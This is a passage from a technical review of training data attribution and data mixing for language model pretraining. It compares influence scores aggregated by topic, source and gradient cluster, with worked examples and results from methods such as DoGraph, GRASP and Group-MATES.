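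Subject matter is also relevant. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematics, appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the 7B model and all 20 in the 35B model. The "Math & Trivia" label combines two subjects, so its influence may come from trivia on factual questions and from mathematics on reasoning questions. The top document for a question about the tallest mountain was a list of trivia questions with answers.

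The evidence therefore favours format and subject over the website, but it cannot separate the two. Researchers could test this further by labelling the scored documents by topic and format, without training another model. If mathematical question-and-answer pages from other websites were equally over-represented, the StackExchange label would add little information.

A causal test would still require retraining. Ruis and colleagues retrained a 7B model without the highest-scoring documents in its fine-tuning data, and accuracy fell more than when they removed random documents. That supports the scoring method but does not test the effect of a whole pretraining source.

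### Topics at different stages of training

The topic analysis in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* uses a different definition of influence. A training example has positive influence if its update brings the model's parameters closer to their final values. Suppose a parameter is at 0 and will end at 10. An update that moves it to 3 reduces the squared distance from 100 to 49, so its influence is 51. An update that moves it to −1 increases the squared distance to 121, so its influence is −21.

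The researchers applied this measure to Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, each with 154 saved checkpoints. A classifier assigned training examples to 26 subject classes. For each interval between checkpoints, the researchers sampled 100 examples per class, ranked all 2,600, and counted how many from each class fell in the top and bottom 5%. If subject made no difference, each class would have about five of the 130 examples at each end. Equal sampling keeps large classes from dominating, but it also means that the results do not measure each class's total contribution.

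In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, science and computing texts were common in the bottom 5% during the first half of training. Later they became less common there and more common in the top 5%, while literature became more common in the bottom 5%. Some developers similarly add more code and mathematics towards the end of training.

The pattern at the top did not hold for all six model sizes. In the two smallest models, science and computing became more common in the bottom 5% towards the end of training. The researchers suggest that small models may go through the same stages more slowly. The scores also depend on the choice of endpoint. Measuring distance to the checkpoint at step 120,000 instead of the final one at step 143,000 gave scores with an average rank correlation of only 0.57 with the originals.

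A training example can also move the model towards its final parameters without improving it at a task, so the researchers computed a second set of scores to estimate how training examples affected the loss on held-out text from four subjects. They used the style of TracIn, a method that multiplies the gradients directly and leaves out H. When the held-out text was about science, science examples were strongly over-represented among the highest-scoring examples early in training. The shift from literature to science did not appear consistently in these scores.

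The subject labels may also be proxies for difficulty or format. The early low scorers included symbolic logic and web pages full of markup code, while one of the high scorers was a transcribed conversation. The researchers say that separating subject from text difficulty remains an open problem.

### Where the sum goes wrong

Sums of scores can be especially misleading for redundant documents, which are common in topics and clusters because these bring similar documents together.

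Heo and colleagues add a correction for every pair of documents in a group. For near-identical documents, the sum of the scores grows in proportion to their number, while the correction grows with its square. Suppose each document has a score of 1, and the correction for m documents is 0.05 × m²:

| Number of similar documents | Sum of scores | Corrected benefit of adding them | Corrected loss from removing them |
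|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The sum overstates the benefit of adding a redundant group and understates the harm of removing it, as in the earlier example of two near-identical documents.

Heo and colleagues tested the correction by retraining small models without groups of very similar examples. They used six combinations of model and dataset, mostly with image data. The rank correlation between the summed scores and the real effects ranged from strong to near zero. The correction raised the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67.

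They also used influence scores to choose data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, selecting 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for each of seven tests. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average result of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from random selection. With the correction, the average was 66.9. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the highest-scoring examples gave 19.4, random selection gave 46.8, and selection with the correction gave 52.7. This is an extreme case because the highest-scoring examples tend to resemble each other. The sum may be less misleading for a broad topic with varied text.

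### Predicting the effect of a whole subset

*GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) tested interactions in pretraining. Its method gives each document a relevance score and a short vector that summarizes how the model processes it. It predicts how useful a subset will be by adding up the relevance scores and adjusting for overlap, using the squared length of the sum of the vectors. The sum of two vectors of length 1 has a squared length of 4 if they point the same way, 2 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite, so the method can distinguish a redundant subset from a varied one.

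The researchers retrained 50-million-parameter models on different subsets of a 10-billion-token web corpus and compared the predicted ranking of the subsets with the actual one. GRASP's rank correlation averaged 0.36 across five tests, while TracIn, the best of the other methods, averaged 0.17. GRASP's relevance scores alone gave 0.09.

Not all of this improvement comes from interactions, because one part of the adjustment is just a sum of the squared lengths of the individual documents' vectors. GRASP's relevance scores alone also did worse than TracIn, so they are a weak baseline. Even the full method ordered only 62% of subset pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

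The size of the change matters, as results on the SciQ science questions show:

| Share of documents kept | Rank correlation, relevance scores only | Rank correlation, full GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.29 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 99% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

When a subset leaves out only 1% of the documents, the adjustment makes no difference. It matters much more when most of the corpus changes, as it can in a mixing experiment. Removing one of 24 equal-sized topics would keep about 96% of the documents, a range in which both predictions were weak. But whole topics probably differ more from each other than sampled subsets do, so their effects may be easier to rank.

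Min and colleagues also summarized their scores by WebOrganizer's topics and formats. For SciQ, informative, article-like pages had positive scores, while notices, support pages and FAQs had negative ones. A question-and-answer format is therefore not always an advantage, although question-and-answer sources ranked high in the study by Ruis and colleagues.

### Different methods, different totals

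A group total also depends on the method that produced the scores. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on five datasets and scored 1,000 documents for each combination.

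Methods from different families ranked the documents very differently. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between methods based on embeddings and those based on shared words.

One method's scores can predict another's well even when the two differ on which documents help. Each test example had its own predictor, and a predictor can succeed by reversing the other method's ranking. This could explain why some gradient methods predicted each other well although their rankings were almost uncorrelated on average. When scores are totalled by group, reversing them would make a helpful group look harmful.

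These experiments used fine-tuning data, so the level of agreement may differ in pretraining. They also compared individual documents, and averaging over a large group could remove some of the disagreement. If the errors are independent, averaging over 10,000 documents makes the typical error 100 times smaller. But averaging does not remove a method's bias toward a particular format. Schoenegger and Roth found that BM25, a word-matching method, often linked documents because they shared a prompt template, while methods based on gradients or embeddings often linked those with similar structure or types of answer. Two methods could therefore give higher scores to different formats, however large the groups are.

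## Can groups be defined by their effect on the model?

Source labels, topics and embedding clusters group documents by origin or content, which can hide differences in effect, as it did with the helpful and harmful forum threads in the earlier example. Researchers can instead group documents by effect, putting two together if training on each would move the model's parameters in similar directions. They do this by clustering the gradients of the documents' losses.

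In *DIDS*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that source labels and text similarity are superficial proxies for how text affects training. Mathematical proofs and computer programs often have similar gradients, even though they usually go into different groups. Two web pages with the same label can also have very different gradients. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) add that a document affects training only through its gradient, so groups that people define in advance risk introducing bias. Ge and colleagues wanted tight groups for a similar reason, although they clustered embeddings.

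K-means groups gradients by length as well as direction. Suppose three documents have the gradients (1, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1). The first two point the same way, but k-means with two clusters puts (1, 0) with (0, 1) because they are closer together. Scaling the gradients to the same length first, as some researchers do with embeddings, avoids this.

### How DoGraph works

A document's gradient depends on the model's current parameters, so it changes during training. Xu, Sun and colleagues' method, DoGraph, therefore keeps forming new groups:

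1. Compute the gradient of each document's loss.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which compresses it to 5,000 numbers.
3. Divide the compressed gradients into 11 groups with k-means.
4. Average the gradients in each group and choose a weight for the group.
5. Update the model with the weighted average, then return to step 1.

The compression is necessary because a gradient has one number for every parameter, which means 300 million for the larger of the two GPT-2-style models in the main experiments. A random projection roughly preserves the distances between gradients, which are all that k-means uses. With 5,000 numbers per gradient, the typical error in a squared distance is about 2%.

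In the best-performing version of DoGraph, the weights keep the combined gradient short and favour groups whose members have similar gradients. The formula doesn't include performance on any test. A group of spam with short, consistent gradients could get a high weight, so the weights don't measure how much each group contributes to a capability.

### What the theorem proves

Xu, Sun and colleagues define a domain as a probability distribution over texts. Their theorem connects the difference between two such distributions, P₁ and P₂, to the difference between their average gradients, ḡ₁ and ḡ₂:

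‖ḡ₁ − ḡ₂‖² = MMD²(P₁, P₂)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are, using a chosen measure of similarity between documents. Here, that similarity is the inner product of the documents' gradients. MMD² is the average similarity within P₁, plus the average similarity within P₂, minus twice the average similarity between P₁ and P₂.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter. In P₁, half the documents have a gradient of 1 and half have 3, and in P₂, half have 0 and half have 2. The average gradients are 2 and 1, so the left side is 1. The average similarity is 4 within P₁, 1 within P₂ and 2 between them, so the right side is 4 + 1 − 2 × 2 = 1.

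The proof simplifies the transformer by replacing the softmax function in the attention layers with a linear approximation and treating the layers that follow as linear. This gives explicit formulas for the gradients, but the equation holds for any model whose gradients have finite averages and variances.

If two groups have different average gradients, the theorem implies that their texts have different distributions. The reverse isn't true, because the forum threads, with effects of 5 and −5, could have the same average gradient as a group of documents that each have no effect. The theorem also compares distributions that someone has already chosen, so it does not show that k-means will find meaningful groups.

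### Results with small models

Xu, Sun and colleagues trained models with 210 and 300 million parameters on SlimPajama-6B, a six-billion-token sample of SlimPajama, and larger models on the Pile. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests. DoReMi gives more weight to sources on which a small model lags furthest behind a reference model. Loss-based reweighting adjusts each document's weight separately.

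| Method | What it reweights | 210M, SlimPajama | 300M, SlimPajama | 1.1B, Pile | 3B, Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | 33.3 | 35.4 | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| DoReMi | Sources | 35.4 | 36.5 | 41.7 | 41.6 |
| RegMix | Sources | 34.1 | 35.7 | 42.1 | 42.2 |
| Loss-based | Single documents | 36.2 | 37.2 | 39.9 | 41.7 |
| DoGraph | Gradient clusters | 36.4 | 37.9 | 42.5 | 43.1 |

DoGraph has the highest average at every size, but its lead over the next best method is only 0.2 to 0.9 points, and the results include no estimate of variation between runs. Several scores are also close to what guessing would give. The 300-million-parameter model scored 27.3% on HellaSwag and 50.8% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 25% and 50%. In the 210-million-parameter model, the SciQ science questions account for about three-quarters of the gain over uniform weights.

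The comparison does not isolate the effect of gradient clusters, because DoGraph also changes its weights during training, while RegMix and DoReMi fix theirs beforehand. On SlimPajama, loss-based reweighting came close to DoGraph without using any groups. A fairer test would apply DoGraph's weighting rule to sources and embedding clusters too.

Shi and colleagues tested this more directly when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 instruction examples. They replaced their gradient clusters with clusters of BERT embeddings and kept the rest of the method the same. Average accuracy on four tests fell from 46.9% to 45.1%. This is evidence that gradients can produce useful groups, but it comes from fine-tuning on instructions and answers rather than pretraining.

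DoGraph's perplexity improved as the number of groups rose from 7 to 11, then worsened. Xu, Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to splitting coherent patterns into inconsistent pieces, but small batches may be a simpler explanation. Their appendix describes clustering the documents in each minibatch, and the GPT-2 runs used minibatches of 48, so 11 groups would contain about four documents each. Averages over even fewer documents would be very noisy. Shi and colleagues, who clustered their whole dataset, found no such decline. Their average score rose from 61.4% with 18 groups to 62.3% with 72 and about 62.7% with 1,152.

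### Sources that start apart and later overlap

Xu, Sun and colleagues also plotted the gradients of documents from named sources while training a small GPT-2 model on a fifth of SlimPajama. Sources such as C4, Wikipedia, books and arXiv formed separate clusters at first, but the clusters later overlapped. The researchers conclude that the model had learned structure common to all the sources, and that source labels matched its gradients less and less.

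Other explanations are possible. An untrained model must first learn which words are common, and these differ between arXiv and Wikipedia. Later gradients may depend more on what is unusual about each document, so variation within a source could hide a remaining difference between sources. The plots also show only two dimensions, and the sources may still be separate in others.

*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a later survey with the same lead author, compares three ways of grouping 115,839 SlimPajama documents. One uses the seven source labels, another clusters Stella embeddings, and the third clusters gradients from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a trained model with about half a billion parameters. Embedding clusters matched the sources more closely than gradient clusters did, and the two kinds of cluster matched each other least. The order was the same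 with 7, 25 and 100 clusters.

The choice of method therefore changes the groups substantially, but low agreement does not show that gradient clusters are better, since random groups would agree with the other partitions even less. Xu, Hao and colleagues conclude that existing comparisons do not show that any one way of defining groups is generally better.

### Using effects within groups

Researchers can also use gradients while keeping named groups. Choi and colleagues start with a given group and look for clusters inside it. They prove that the usual influence estimate for a group is equivalent to treating the whole group as one cluster.

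Suppose one document would shift a parameter by 3 and another would shift it by −1. The estimate for the pair is the sum, 2. If we multiply each shift by the number of documents, we get points at 6 and −2, whose average is also 2. Choi and colleagues show that computing the influence estimate is equivalent to finding the centre with the smallest total squared distance to these points, weighted by the curvature of the loss. The usual estimate keeps only this centre, so it would be the same for two documents that each shift the parameter by 1, even though their points have no spread.

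They then divided each group into two clusters and gave each cluster's effect its own adjustable weight. They tested this by predicting the effects of removing random groups from the training data of three image classifiers. The table gives R², the share of variation in the reference effects that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | One weight for the group | A weight for each of two clusters |
|---|---|---|
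| Dogfish (dogs and fish) | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 0.965 | 0.975 |

The reference effects came from a more exact calculation of how the model would respond near its current parameters. Choi and colleagues did not retrain the models, so the experiment does not show that two clusters predict retraining better. They did find that a group can contain quite different effects. On MNIST, the two clusters' effects on the ten digits had a median cosine similarity of −0.03, where 1 means the same pattern and −1 the opposite.

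In earlier work, Ley and colleagues grouped data mainly to save computation, and this made attribution up to 10 to 50 times faster. They tested several grouping methods, including random groups and k-means on gradients, using small tabular, image and text datasets. Their largest model was BERT. They took gradients only for the activations just before the model's final layer. These gradients are much smaller than gradients for all the model's parameters.

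The choice of groups affected accuracy. With 64 examples per group, the highest-scoring random groups contained roughly equal numbers of helpful and harmful examples, while every example in the highest-scoring gradient group was helpful. When Ley and colleagues removed the half of the data scored as least useful from QNLI, a language test, and retrained BERT, accuracy was 84.2% if they had scored the data in groups of 1,024 and 64.8% if they had scored examples individually. Averaging over similar examples may have reduced the noise in the scores.

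### Documents that change each other's value

Groups of documents with similar gradients are likely to contain redundant text, which makes the sum of their influence scores misleading. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, address this with a method called Group-MATES. They train a partly trained language model briefly on pairs of documents and measure how its loss changes on 128 reference examples. They then fine-tune an embedding model on 80,000 such pairs to predict the effect of a pair from its text. Before fine-tuning adjusts two constants, the prediction is

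effect of the pair = I₁ + (1 − s) · I₂

Here I₁ and I₂ are the documents' individual effects, and s is the similarity of their embeddings, from −1 to 1. If each document has an effect of 1, the pair's predicted effect is 2 when s = 0 and 1.2 when s = 0.8. When s = −0.5, it is 2.5, because the documents strengthen each other. One such pair was a problem that required a greatest common divisor and a text that defined the term.

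The method chooses training data by dividing documents into 10,000 clusters using the new embeddings and selecting documents within each cluster. Yu and colleagues tested it with models of 412 million and 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on about 30 billion tokens. The scores below are for the smaller model on 22 tasks, on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 100.

| Selection method | Score |
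|---|---|
| Random selection | 21.4 |
| Group-MATES without interactions between documents | 22.7 |
| Group-MATES with ordinary BGE embedding clusters | 23.3 |
| Full Group-MATES | 23.5 |

Replacing the effect-based clusters with ordinary embedding clusters removed only about an eighth of the gain over random selection, while ignoring interactions removed about a third. The clusters mainly save computation in this method, so they might matter more in one that gives each cluster a single weight. The gain over random selection was smaller for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, from 29.5 to 30.7.

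### Groups that change and have no names

It is hard to attribute an effect to a group whose members keep changing. If DoGraph gives group 3 a high weight early in training and again later, the two weights may apply to different documents. Comparing the groups' centres doesn't help, because DoGraph draws a new random matrix for each round, which changes the coordinates. Gradients from different models are not directly comparable either.

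Researchers can still compare which documents are grouped together by forming groups at several checkpoints, or with several models, and calculating the NMI between the partitions. They could also keep the groups from one checkpoint for the rest of the experiment. Shi and colleagues offer some evidence that the model used to form the groups has little effect on performance. Average scores were 62.3%, 62.4% and 62.5% with models of 500 million, one billion and eight billion parameters. But similar scores do not show that the groups were the same. Ruis and colleagues found almost no correlation between two models' document scores, so the groups are worth comparing directly.

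Gradient clusters also lack names, although researchers can sometimes describe them afterwards. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) grouped coding instructions into four gradient clusters. In a manual check of 400 examples, 82% matched their cluster's main category, such as "SQL & Front-End". Other clusters are harder to name. *GradientSpace* (2025) reports one that combined finance and coding, and its typical words included "function", "return" and "price".

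In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) looked for directions shared by the gradients of 5,000 instruction examples. Each example could combine several directions, so the directions did not divide the examples into separate groups. The clearest directions corresponded to tasks such as arithmetic and grammar correction rather than topics. Rosser tested some of the names given to the directions by moving the model's parameters along them. For the "bulleted lists" direction, this raised the share of responses with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%. However, only 43 of the 500 directions had even modest agreement among their examples' gradients, and most appeared to be noise or broad mixtures. Web pages are more varied than instructions, so naming pretraining groups may be harder.

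### The cost of gradients

Computing a gradient takes more computation than computing an embedding because it also requires a backward pass through the model. Shi and colleagues reduced this computation by using a 500-million-parameter model and only the last 10% of its layers. They estimate that clustering one billion tokens takes 3.3 GPU-hours with gradients and 1.5 with embeddings, compared with about 102 for training the eight-billion-parameter model on the same text.

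At these rates, clustering CLIMB's 500 billion tokens once would take about 1,650 GPU-hours with gradients and 750 with embeddings. Storing 5,000 numbers for each of 500 million documents would take about 10 terabytes, five times the earlier estimate for embeddings. A large developer could afford this, but regrouping the whole corpus repeatedly would multiply the GPU-hours. DoGraph avoids this if it clusters only the current minibatch. Xu, Sun and colleagues report that DoGraph took 4.5% longer than RegMix in one comparison.

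Yu and colleagues reduce the computation needed by measuring effects for only a sample and training an embedding model to predict the rest. Data selection accounted for 12.2% of total computation with their smaller model and 6.7% with the larger one.

### The circularity objection

If we group documents by their measured effects, the groups will appear to explain those effects even if the differences are due to chance. For example, suppose 1,000 documents have no real effect, and their influence scores are random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If we put the higher-scoring half in one group and the lower-scoring half in another, the groups average about 0.8 and −0.8, and the split explains 64% of the variance in the scores. If we scored the same documents in an independent training run, both groups would average about zero.

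Clustering whole gradients carries less of this risk than sorting by a single score, because the clusters don't depend on one test. But the same problem can affect comparisons between partitions. Yu and colleagues found that documents within their effect-based clusters had more similar influence than documents within BGE clusters. This is partly true by construction, because they trained their embeddings to predict influence.

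Researchers therefore need to test the groups on models other than those used to form them. Ley and colleagues did this by retraining models after removing high- or low-scoring groups. For pretraining, researchers could cluster gradients from one model, fix each document's group, and then train a swarm of new proxy models with different random seeds. If the coefficients still differed between groups, chance variation in the original gradients could not explain the difference. None of the pretraining studies discussed here reports such a test.

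Even a successful test would not show which property of the text caused the effect. That would take an experiment that changes one property at a time, like the one suggested earlier for HellaSwag.
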